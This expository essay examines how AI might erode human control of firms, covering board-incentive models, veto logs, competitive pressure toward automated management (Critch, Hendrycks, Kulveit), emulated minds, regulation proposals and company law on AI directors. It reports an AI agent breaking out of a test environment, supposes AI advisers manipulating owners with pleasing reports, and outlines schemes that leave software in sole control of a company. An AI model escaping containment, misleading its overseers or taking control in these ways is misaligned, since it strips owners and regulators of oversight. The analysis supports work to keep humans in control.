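The CEO spends effort looking for deals and then has to judge whether each one is worth doing. She can judge some herself. When she can't, the board can help, but asking for help suggests that she is less able than the average replacement, and an independent board would then fire her. She can instead consult the AI privately and almost for free, and the firm can't prevent it. Ferreira and Li assume that the board gives better advice than the AI, and that the AI always offers an answer, so she can't be sure whether it has solved her problem.

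The owners want the chief executive to go to the board. They can influence her through her bonus and through the directors' independence, which Ferreira and Li measure as the chance that the board is willing to fire a chief executive who has shown weakness.

The figures in Ferreira and Li's charts illustrate this if a good deal is worth $100 million. The board's help succeeds 60% of the time. The chief executive gets a $4 million bonus for a success, and keeping her job is worth $4.8 million to her. Without AI, asking the board gains her 60% of $4 million, or $2.4 million. A 50% chance of dismissal costs her the same amount, so 50% is the most board independence the owners can have without deterring her from asking.

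Now she gets an AI that solves 20% of the problems she can't. This gives her an expected bonus of $800,000 at no risk, so the board's advantage shrinks to $1.6 million. At a 50% risk of dismissal, she would keep the problem to herself and follow the AI, even though the board is three times as likely to be right.

To stop this, the owners make the board friendlier. Her job is now safer, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep her looking for deals. But a smaller bonus makes the board's help worth less to her, so the board has to become friendlier still. The owners do best with a bonus of about $3.3 million and a 28% chance of dismissal. The firm then keeps more weak chief executives than it should, but chief executives gain nothing overall because the lower pay cancels out the extra security.

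In the end, the chief executive still brings her hard problems to the board and never follows the AI's advice on them, but the board has become weaker because she could follow that advice.

An AI that makes the chief executive better at her own work increases the firm's earnings but still weakens the board, for a different reason. She needs a smaller bonus to make an effort, and a smaller bonus gives her less reason to ask for help. If AI also let her handle problems one and a half times as hard as before, the chance of dismissal in the example would fall to about 23%.

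If the AI's success rate reached the board's 60%, she would stop asking the directors. They could still fire her, but they would no longer hear about the deals she had failed to understand. Most chief executives in the Dataiku survey already rated an AI agent's advice at least as highly as a human board member's. A whole board may know more than any one member, but a chief executive who believes the AI is as good as the board will act on that belief.

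### Giving the board AI as well

Directors can use AI too, but Ferreira and Li find that this only partly restores their position. If AI raises the success rate of the board's advice from 60% to 80%, the same 20 points that the chief executive's AI gained, the chance of dismissal recovers to about 42%. It stays below the original 50% because her bonus is still smaller than it was before AI. A full recovery would require the board's advice to succeed 92% of the time. So an improvement in AI that helped both sides equally would still weaken the board.

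In the model, AI that helps directors discover problems the chief executive is hiding makes no difference. The owners have already set her pay and the board's independence so that she discloses problems herself, and she faces the same treatment whether she discloses them or the board finds out. In a firm that had set pay or independence badly, such an AI would be useful because it would uncover some of what she hid.

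Ferreira and Li offer no data, and some of their assumptions are convenient. They rule out large severance payments, which could also make a chief executive less afraid to admit weakness. They also let owners choose how independent the board is, whereas the main American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Those companies might appoint directors who formally qualify as independent but are friendly to the chief executive, or they might keep a tough board that the chief executive consults less.

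The assumption that matters most for an AI executive is that finding deals is a "messy job" only a person can do, which guarantees that a human holds the post. In an extension, they let the AI find some deals. At first the owners pay the chief executive more, so that she doesn't quietly leave the search to the AI. Once the AI is good enough, the firm still has a human chief executive but largely doesn't need her, so the owners stop paying her to search, and both her bonus and her risk of dismissal fall to their minimum.

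### A human veto, and a record of its use

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the AI proposes and the human decides. A firm could instead let the AI decide and give a human only a veto. In *Rise of the Machines*, Parry, Cohen and Bhattacharya (2016) argued that organisations could effectively delegate leadership decisions to an AI, as long as they first devised "crucial safeguarding conditions". They considered AI leadership with and without a human veto, and proposed keeping a log of vetoes.

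*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) names these arrangements. In a "Centaur" the human leads and the AI assists. In a "Minotaur" the AI leads with a human in the loop, and in "Pure AI" the human is outside the loop. The paper also warns of drift toward hidden dominance by either humans or AI. This warning applies well to the veto, because once the human in a Centaur stops disagreeing with the AI, the arrangement is in practice a Minotaur.

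Without a veto, no human can stop a particular decision in time, even if a board can still replace the AI. It is less clear that a veto improves decisions, because whoever decides last can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Ferreira and Li describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which this trade-off usually favours giving the AI the final decision.

Suppose an AI gets 95 of every 100 decisions right. A human reviewer catches two of the five mistakes but also overturns four of the 95 sound decisions. The firm ends up with 93 good decisions, two fewer than without the reviewer. *Putting a human in the loop* found in an experiment that letting people adjust automated recommendations made the results less accurate. However, counting mistakes treats them all as equally serious. If one of the two mistakes the reviewer caught would have bankrupted the firm, preventing it would far outweigh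 the loss of four sound decisions. This is a good argument for reserving vetoes for decisions that the firm can't undo.

A log would show whether anyone uses the veto. In 1997, Aghion and Tirole similarly listed counting how often bosses overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority. They warned that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate won't propose a project that he knows his boss will reject.

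The same problem would affect an AI that had learned from past vetoes. Suppose two firms each log two vetoes in a thousand decisions. In one, the AI has learned what the chief executive will tolerate and proposes only that, so she has a lot of influence without intervening. In the other, the chief executive would approve almost anything. The logs would look the same, but a firm could find out which case it is in by occasionally inserting a deliberately bad proposal to see whether the chief executive stops it. It could also ask her to record her own choice on a sample of decisions before she sees the AI's.

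### Prediction and judgement

The models so far treat knowing which project is best as a single ability. Many economists would divide it in two, and conclude that better AI makes human executives more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that recent AI mainly lowers the cost of prediction, which is only one input into a decision. Another is judgement, which means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. An AI might estimate a 10% chance that closing a factory will lead to a strike, but someone still has to decide how bad a strike would be and how much the firm should care about the town.

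Better prediction can make this kind of judgement more useful. Suppose a firm can take a safe option worth $2 million, or a risky one that gains $10 million in good conditions and loses $10 million in bad ones. If good and bad conditions are equally likely and unpredictable, the risky option averages zero, so the firm always takes the safe one and has little use for a careful estimate of the risky outcomes. With a perfect forecast, it takes the risky option in good conditions and the safe one in bad conditions, for an average of $6 million. Knowing what each outcome is worth then becomes useful. Agrawal and colleagues likewise conclude that better prediction lets firms take riskier decisions, and that their results may vary more because of it.

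There is some sign that demand for people to oversee AI is rising. *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (Schmitt, 2024; a later version has data up to August 2026) counts 258 organisations with a human executive in charge of AI at chief level, up from single digits before 2020. About half created a new post, and the rest added AI to an existing one. But this is evidence only about formal authority. A chief AI officer who can't follow what the systems are doing has, like any overloaded boss, the formal right to decide but little real control over decisions.

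Gans raised a version of this problem in slides for the same project, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), under the heading "Inattention and Real Machine Authority". He asked what follows if human judgement gets worse as it has to cover a wider range of situations. The machine may then have real authority in some of them. So even if only people can supply judgement, and it becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, they may not have enough of it for every situation.

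Mind simulation threatens the argument more directly, because it lets an AI predict judgement too. An AI with a record of a chief executive's past choices can estimate how much she would mind a strike, and use that estimate in place of her judgement. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a good simulation of her judgement raises α, because the AI then favours what she would have picked. At α = 1 and e = 0.95, being informed herself is worth only $5 million of a possible $100 million. A better simulation therefore gives her less reason to inform herself and gives the AI more real authority, although she would still get the decisions she wanted.

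That comfort depends on the simulation being accurate. An executive who believes α is 0.95 when it is really 0.5 will check far too little, and may take years to find out. Even a perfect copy of her values would need the facts she applies them to. Ferreira and Li mention a model by Huang and Ouyang (2025) in which AI advisers are unbiased, unlike human ones, but can't easily take in "soft" information, such as an executive's impression that a rival's founder is tired and would like to sell. Executives may lose this advantage if AI joins more of the meetings where people form such impressions.

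Past choices also can't settle a question that the executive has never faced. If a founder must decide for the first time whether her company will sell to the military, she may not have a view until she has thought about it. An AI can still produce a plausible prediction of what she would say. If she reads the prediction before forming her own view and finds it reasonable, she may adopt it, and nobody will know what she would have decided alone.

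Some of what people call judgement is a choice about what the firm is for, rather than a skill. A family that would rather keep control of its firm than grow faster is making this kind of choice, so a better judge could not correct it as a mistake. The family has the right to choose because it owns the firm. Simulation of human minds could make human judgement nearly worthless as labour and leave this right intact. The owners might need to use it only a few times a year to keep real control, provided that they decide what they want before they ask the AI.

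## Arguments that competition would shift control to AI

A family that would rather keep control of its firm than grow faster can do so only while the firm survives. Several writers on AI risk argue that firms with humans in charge eventually won't survive, because rivals that hand their decisions to AI will take their customers and investors. The argument has five steps:

1. AI makes business decisions faster, better or more cheaply than people do.
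2. Firms that delegate more decisions to AI outcompete firms that delegate fewer.
3. Owners and lenders notice this and put their money into the firms that delegate.
4. Human review of AI decisions becomes a cost that firms can't afford, so they cut it.
5. Control passes to AI, although nobody ever chose that it should.

This argument only requires AI to make decisions well enough to win business. The AI doesn't have to want power or be able to simulate a human mind. If the argument is right, human predominance could end long before AI reaches the threshold in the 2021 theory. But the argument's proponents rely on reasoning, historical comparisons and stories about the future, and they don't all defend the same steps.

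### Where AI has the advantage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resource use. They also argue that AI scales in a way that people can't. A firm may take years to train one good regional manager, but it can copy an AI manager for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and update every copy at once. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will also be more reliable than human labour.

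Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI will be especially good at goals that people can measure easily over short periods, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful when nobody can score the result. One of his examples is that an increase in someone's wealth on paper is easier to measure than an increase in their effective control over resources.

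On this view, a firm would let AI run its advertising, where sales figures arrive within hours, long before it let AI choose which company to buy. METR's finding that models do worse at tasks without a checkable answer is consistent with this. Speed also matters less for some of the largest decisions. If regulators take nine months to approve a merger, a firm gains little by deciding on it in a minute instead of a week.

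AI already does a lot of skilled work at some companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. This measures the agents' work rather than their control, because an agent can run experiments all day without choosing what to research.

### Whether rivals would have to follow

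*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes the "production web", the best-known story of firms following one another into automation. In this story, software analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff for them and settle some conflicts. It replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive, and companies that don't adopt it begin to fall behind.

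The automated companies can negotiate and close deals faster, and they begin to trade heavily with one another. Eventually they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it, and their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. This trade could greatly increase the pressure on other firms. A supplier might match its rivals on price and quality and still lose a contract because it takes three days to get human approval.

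Critch retells the story twice with the same ending, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to rejoin them. By this reasoning, persuading one company to keep its human chief executive would achieve very little.

Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Firms will use different AI systems under different amounts of supervision, and copy what succeeds. He also argues that selection will favour selfish AI. For instance, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. Competition could shift control to AI even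 if every AI were honest, so the argument about control doesn't depend on this claim.

How quickly competition would remove human-led firms depends on how much human control slows their growth. Suppose human-led and AI-led firms start with equal shares of a market, and the AI-led group grows by 10% a year. If the human-led group grows by 9.5%, it still has about 48% of the market after twenty years. If it grows by only 5%, its share falls to about 28%. In a business that competes only on price, a small added cost from human control could drive firms out much sooner.

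However, badly run firms can last for decades. For a study published in 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and found that many were poorly managed. Poor management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son. Firms with little competition could presumably keep human executives for a long time too, even if AI would do better.

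Some customers might also pay extra for human leadership. Kulveit and colleagues say people steer the economy partly by buying in line with their values, but they expect this influence to weaken if people's share of total spending falls. Even before then, customers would find it hard to favor human-led firms because they can't see who really makes a firm's decisions. A human figurehead would reassure most of them. The preference might protect firms whose clients know the people in charge, such as private banks, but it would do little for ball-bearing manufacturers.

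### Owners, lenders and the power to dismiss

Kulveit and colleagues argue that investors will favour AI-driven firms because they can grow without finding and training people. Lenders may be harder to convince. Suppose a bank has lent a firm $100 million, and dropping human review would raise the firm's expected profit by $5 million a year but also raise its yearly risk of collapse from 1% to 3%. Shareholders might accept this, especially if they also own shares in hundreds of other firms. The bank gets none of the extra profit, and its expected loss rises by up to $2 million a year, so it would charge more interest or make human review a condition of the loan.

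Shareholders could still remove an AI executive through the board. It might be easier to dismiss than a person because it would have no severance pay and no personal ties to the directors. The board could also test a replacement on last year's decisions before appointing it. Humans would then keep final authority, even if they never made an operating decision.

But the threat of dismissal is useful only if owners can recognise bad management and have a better replacement. If every candidate AI runs on the same underlying model, switching between them may make little difference. The firm may also have no human who could take over. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. A company that stopped training general managers in 2027 might have nobody ready to run it in 2037, even if the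 AI performed worse than expected.

### How review disappears

Hendrycks expects people to check AI decisions carefully at first, then remove the checks for efficiency after months or years without needing to correct anything. Removing them can be a mistake even for the firm. A record of a thousand decisions without a serious error is statistically compatible with an error rate of about one in 330, which is too high to stop checking if a single error could bankrupt the firm.

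Competition can lead firms to stop reviewing their AI's decisions even when they would all prefer to keep the reviews. Suppose two rivals each earn $10 million a year if both review. If only one stops, it earns $12 million and the other earns $6 million. If both stop, neither has an advantage and both suffer more errors, so they earn $8 million each. Each firm earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop and end up earning less than when they started.

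People may not notice when they lose control. Christiano doubts there would be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. He also imagines leaders who are still nominally in charge giving an order one day and finding that nothing happens.

Critics of Critch's story argued that an AI that faithfully served a company's shareholders wouldn't let the company drift away from what they want, an objection that applies to all of these accounts. A faithful AI chief executive would warn the board, and might help it strike a deal with rival boards or ask the government for a rule. Critch replied that the AI might well warn the board, but that the board would tell it to carry on because the competition wasn't slowing down. His critics answered that an AI isn't faithful if it keeps its board happy from day to day while leading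 it toward an outcome it doesn't want.

The critics are right that faithful AI would make a large difference. If an AI would obey an order to stop, its board keeps final authority, however seldom it gives the order. But the AI's faithfulness wouldn't reduce what a firm loses by stopping while its rivals carry on. Firms also can't yet be sure that their AI will be faithful. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, Faisal reports. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

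### When firms no longer need people

Who controls firms matters partly because it affects how firms treat people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms serve human interests fairly well today mainly because they need humans. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. To make money, a firm has to please customers who can go elsewhere and keep staff who can strike, resign or refuse an order.

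AI could weaken each of these constraints. Once AI can do the work, strikes no longer stop production, and industries that people avoid for moral reasons can use machines instead. Once AI manages a firm, there may be nobody inside it who would refuse to poison a river. Firms would need human customers for longer, but most households get their money from work. As wages shrink, firms earn less from making what people want, and they may earn more by supplying other automated firms.

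In the milder version of this future, people stay rich through investments or state payments while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the severe version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that politics would correct this. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government funded by taxes on AI firms depends less on its citizens, as some oil states do now.

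*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. This assumption is questionable because AI developers still depend on human workers to build chips and power stations, and on paying customers. If households lose their incomes, firms that sell to them lose revenue that might have paid for more AI. Voters who lose their jobs can also oppose new data centres while their votes still count. A backlash might therefore come before firms can manage without people, though it might only delay the loss of human influence.

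Labour's share of US GDP has also stayed close to 60% for over a century, even as electricity, mass production and computers spread. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete for those too. Their argument depends on AI matching people at nearly everything, but firms could stop needing human executives once AI matched them at executive work, well before they stopped needing human workers and customers.

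### Firms run by copied people

Even a firm with no human workers or customers could have human shareholders. The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of an economy like this, run by simulated human minds, in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that the first truly smart machines will be whole-brain emulations, or "ems", each made by scanning a human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. An em would fully meet the condition in the 2021 theory.

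A new em, or emulated human mind, would be no wiser than the person it came from, but a firm could train it once and copy it a million times. If the training took ten years, that would come to about five minutes per copy. Firms would make more copies whenever an em's pay was higher than the cost of running it, so wages would fall to roughly that cost, which is much less than a human needs to live on. Firms would also copy only the most productive people, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand of them.

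Ems could also run much faster than people. Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a human board that met every three months would seem to the em to meet about once every 250 years. He suggests the economy might double every few weeks, in which case the market would grow several times over while the board considered a plan for one quarter.

Human managers would lose their jobs, but ems would still need managing. Hanson expects em bosses to run faster than their subordinates, which would give the bosses time to supervise more ems. A manager could also make a short-lived copy of herself, which he calls a "spur", to do one task and then end or retire. This could greatly reduce what Aghion and Tirole call overload, because a boss who can make a hundred copies of herself need not approve proposals she hasn't read. Em executives could therefore keep real authority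 over their firms in a way that busy human executives can't.

In this scenario, human executives lose out mainly because they are slow and expensive, not because their replacements have better judgement. According to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson told a seminar that brain emulations, or ems, were a good guess for the source of the next great economic transition, sometime in the next century. Capable language models arrived first, and they could displace executives in the same way, since firms can also copy them and run them quickly. But a language model might lack the human values that an em would inherit from the person it copied.

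Hanson expects humans to survive as owners. At the start of the transition they own the land, the companies and the computers. If their investments kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year, so even a small stake could support someone. People with no assets, insurance or help from others could starve. Hanson compares the owners to retired people today. Workers could outvote retirees but don't seize their savings. Ems would depend on the same laws and financial institutions as humans, so taking humans' property would put their own at risk.

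This comparison is only partly reassuring. Workers respect retirees' pensions partly because they hope to draw their own. Hanson expects ems to retire too, by running more slowly and cheaply. They might therefore have a similar motive, but other kinds of AI might not.

The economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* isn't very rigorous, even if one accepts that ems are possible. In a shorter review, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argued that Hanson tacitly treats ems as just as human as anyone else. Caplan thought a neutral author would have spent about half the book on biological humans, but Hanson spent about 2% on them. Hanson's case that humans would do well as owners is therefore one of the less developed parts of the book.

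### Owning a firm without understanding it

An owner could collect dividends from a firm she did not control. To control it, she would need to know that it would change course if she told it to, and be able to find out whether it had.

Most shareholders already own companies they don't understand. Someone with a pension in an index fund may own small stakes in thousands of firms and be unable to name fifty of them. She relies on people who do understand those firms. Auditors check the accounts, journalists look for fraud, and rival investors buy badly managed firms and replace the managers. AI could do these jobs too. The owner might be well protected if the AI that audited a firm came from a different developer than the AI that ran it, since two copies of the same model might make the same mistakes.

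Owners could also enforce some of their wishes more easily than others. An owner who wants money can check her bank balance and try to spend it. If she wants the firm to treat its suppliers well, she has to rely on reports, which an AI could write to please her. Christiano fears that advisers will manipulate investors into thinking they have changed the world. An owner could guard against this by occasionally ordering something visible, such as moving a warehouse, and sending a person to check.

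Owners can also lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite their strong starting position. This was partly because they owned land while factories created much of the new wealth. People who hold shares in the leading AI firms might fare better, but most people in the world own no shares at all.

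### Binding every rival at once

A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the reason to cut human review. In the example of the two rivals, a law requiring both to keep human review would leave each with $10 million instead of $8 million, so both should support the law. Similar rules already require listed companies to pay for outside audits. The audits are expensive, but they don't put a company behind its listed rivals, which have to pay too.

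Competition between countries makes it harder to protect human control through regulation. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly a stopgap, because the more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it. A large market has some protection, since its regulators can impose rules on any firm that wants to sell there. Even there, a firm could obey a review rule by paying someone to sign everything, which would preserve only formal human authority.

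Two proposals for coordinating AI developers came out on 30 November 2026. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not suggest where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

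In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman accept part of the competition argument. They credit commercial competition with driving progress and giving people choice, but they also want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. After an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Constantin quotes the company as saying it did this "at a real competitive cost". This is evidence that caution puts a company at a disadvantage, but also that a leading company can sometimes withstand it. Altman and Brockman also don't think that aligned AI would be enough to keep people in control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control"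 if it is vastly beyond our understanding.

Altman said in 2025 that he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company run by an AI chief executive. In November 2026 he called giving control to AI a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The two views are consistent if a human board keeps the power to overrule and replace the AI, and knows enough to use that power.

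The other proposal came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would aim to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and quickly report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The first aim would put humans on the loop, but the AI Security Institute's warning suggests that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for more capable systems.

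Both proposals are aimed at the companies that make AI, so neither would stop an insurer from giving its chief executive's job to a model that anyone can buy. They could still help the insurer's directors, because a diligent board has a better chance of checking a model's decisions if people can monitor the model. Governments would also find it far easier to enforce limits on a handful of AI developers than to make sure that millions of companies properly review their AI's decisions.

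## Laws on who may hold office and who must oversee AI

Company law in many countries already reserves some top posts for humans. These rules determine who can hold formal authority over a company, but how far they protect humans' real authority depends on what they require the person in the post to do.

### Which posts need a human

About two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its rules matter well beyond the state. Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person. Section 142, which covers officers such as the chief executive, has no such requirement, and it lets a firm define officers' titles and duties largely as it likes, through its bylaws or a board resolution. But the section also refers to the "person" who holds an office and to vacancies through death, so a court might decide that an officer must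 at least be a legal person, such as a company.

Whether an AI can hold the title of officer may not matter much, because human directors could let it set prices, hire staff and negotiate with suppliers without the title. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law normally requires only that a company's affairs be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Under a federal law of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is attributable to the party bound by the contract.

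A company listed in the United States would still need humans in senior positions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief, or whoever performs similar functions, to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

German law requires a chief executive to be human. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, in the English translation published by the legal database juris, allows only a natural person with full legal capacity to sit on the management board, which includes the chief executive. Directors of private companies must also be natural persons, according to a translation of the relevant act from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. A German firm therefore can't appoint an AI chief executive under a human board, though Delaware's law on officers may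 allow this arrangement.

Section 76 also requires the management board to run the company "on its own responsibility". German lawyers generally take this to mean that the managers can't hand core leadership decisions to anyone else, and that shareholders can't order them to follow an AI. In private companies, however, shareholders can give directors binding instructions. An owner who wanted an AI to run her company could therefore appoint a human director and tell him to carry out every lawful decision the AI made.

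Section 155 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have only one director who is a natural person. The Act's official notes explain that the other directors can be any legal person, including another company. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't be a director itself, but a company that does whatever an AI decides could be one. On a board with one human and two such companies, the companies could outvote the human every time.

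Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015. Section 156A would require every director to be a natural person, and would make any other appointment void and a criminal offence. But ministers had not brought the ban fully into force by August 2026. Companies can still have corporate directors, according to the law firm Burness Paull's guide *Appointing and resigning company directors*.

### A human director who always follows the AI

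None of these laws forbids a director from agreeing with an AI every time. Directors' duties to the company do limit the practice, and courts have worked out those duties in cases about human advisers and subordinates.

In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors can't give up duties central to managing the company, but that an informed decision to delegate a task is itself a use of their business judgement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent. They had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, and had seen no documents to support the price. Directors who approved an AI's merger proposal in the same way would run a similar risk.

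In 1986 Delaware began letting companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have done so. A director who carelessly approved an AI's proposals in good faith would therefore seldom have to pay damages.

Section 141(e) also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers or employees, or on any other carefully chosen person they reasonably believe to be an expert. An AI is not an officer, an employee or a person, so a director who relies directly on its advice may not have this protection. The director probably is protected if a human finance chief presents the AI's analysis as her own report. The rule therefore gives firms a reason to put a human between the AI and the board, even if that person changes nothing in the AI's analysis.

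British directors have a statutory duty to exercise independent judgement. They can delegate, but they must go on supervising what they delegate and must know enough about the business to do so. A court held this when it disqualified three former directors of Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ran up enormous losses that his superiors in London failed to notice. A director who couldn't explain what the company's AI was doing would struggle to meet that standard.

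British law also recognises "shadow directors", people whose instructions the board is used to following. Section 170 of the Act applies directors' duties to them as far as possible. An AI that the board always obeys has this kind of influence, but it cannot be a shadow director because it is not a legal person. The company that supplies the AI is a legal person and might qualify if it used the AI to steer the board, although the Act makes an exception for professional advice.

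Directors' legal duties could also push them to follow an AI's advice. Courts tend to look more at how directors reached a decision than at how it turned out. Suppose an AI advises a board to keep a division. If the directors follow the advice and the company loses $200 million, they can show the court a long analysis and minutes of their discussion. If they sell the division instead and the company loses the same amount, shareholders suing them can use the analysis as proof that the board had been warned. As AI advice improves, cautious directors may become more afraid to overrule it than to follow it.

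### Someone to sue or disqualify

A company with money or insurance can pay damages to customers or creditors whether or not a human runs it. But replacing a human executive with an AI removes a decision-maker who can be personally liable. "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law," Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall, adding that nobody can vouch that it is fit and proper to sit on a board.

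Many of the rules rely on deterring individuals. Germany bars people from management boards for five years after a conviction for offences such as failing to file for insolvency. If a German company insures its managers against liability, they must still pay at least 10% of any loss themselves, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed yearly salary, whereas an AI has no salary from which to pay.

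Disqualification also depends on being able to identify the person disqualified. In Britain the appointment of a disqualified person is void, and since November 2025 individuals have had to verify their identity before acting as directors. A company could appoint a disqualified AI the next day under another name. It is unclear whether a ban on one model should cover an updated version released a month later, or the thousands of copies that other firms are using.

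A legislature could avoid these problems by making the AI's owner liable for its decisions. The owner can be threatened with losing money, but might know little about a given decision and have had no practical chance to prevent it.

### Companies with nobody in them

Some companies don't need a board. According to Justia's *2017 Delaware Code* (2017), the stockholders of a Delaware close corporation, a private company with few owners, can manage it themselves. A stockholder can be another company, so this rule doesn't obviously require a human either. But stockholders who manage the company take on the liabilities of directors, so they can still be sued.

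American limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible still. Their owners, known as members, can write almost any rules they like for how the firm makes decisions. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could use this freedom to leave a company under the control of software:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
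2. She adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's private rulebook, under which the LLC will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and perhaps some money, to the LLC.
4. She resigns, leaving the LLC with no members.

The LLC would be a legal person and the program still wouldn't, but the program would make all the LLC's decisions. Courts and regulators could intervene, but no human inside the firm would have the right to overrule the program. Humans would no longer predominate within the firm, in law or in practice, even if the program weren't at all intelligent.

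The main objection is that an LLC may not outlive its last member. Many states follow a model law that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. In another version of the scheme, two LLCs own each other, so neither is ever without a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2019 that courts would not read the statutes to allow companies without people, which no legislature had intended. Neither writer could cite a court decision that settled the matter.

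If Bayern is right, his scheme could also work abroad. A British company with one human director can appoint any legal person as its second, so an American LLC with no members could in principle serve on its board.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. LoPucki argued that software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that these "algorithmic entities" would do best at first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller is the biggest advantage. Governments would find such entities hard to stop because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and because a company can move to a place with looser rules. Britain has since started checking directors' identities, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting who owns them.

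For ordinary business, the drawback of a company without owners is that nobody receives its profits. A car maker's shareholders might want an AI to run it, but they would also want their dividends. Bayern's scheme is therefore more worrying as a tool for criminals, or for someone who wants a program to outlive them, than as a threat to human executives' jobs.

In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller considered companies that still have owners. They expect AI to replace human boards first in subsidiaries with very limited functions. A subsidiary that only holds patents and collects royalties would be an easy case. Since personal liability can't deter an AI director, they think company law would have to regulate more directly the goals an AI-run company may pursue. Many countries would also have to drop their rules that directors be natural persons. Until then,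 a firm could get much the same result by appointing human directors to the subsidiary and having them approve the AI's decisions.

The parent company's human board could still replace a subsidiary's AI, but directors responsible for five hundred such subsidiaries would be like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has the right to overrule subordinates but too many of them to review their decisions closely.

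### Bills to keep AI out of office

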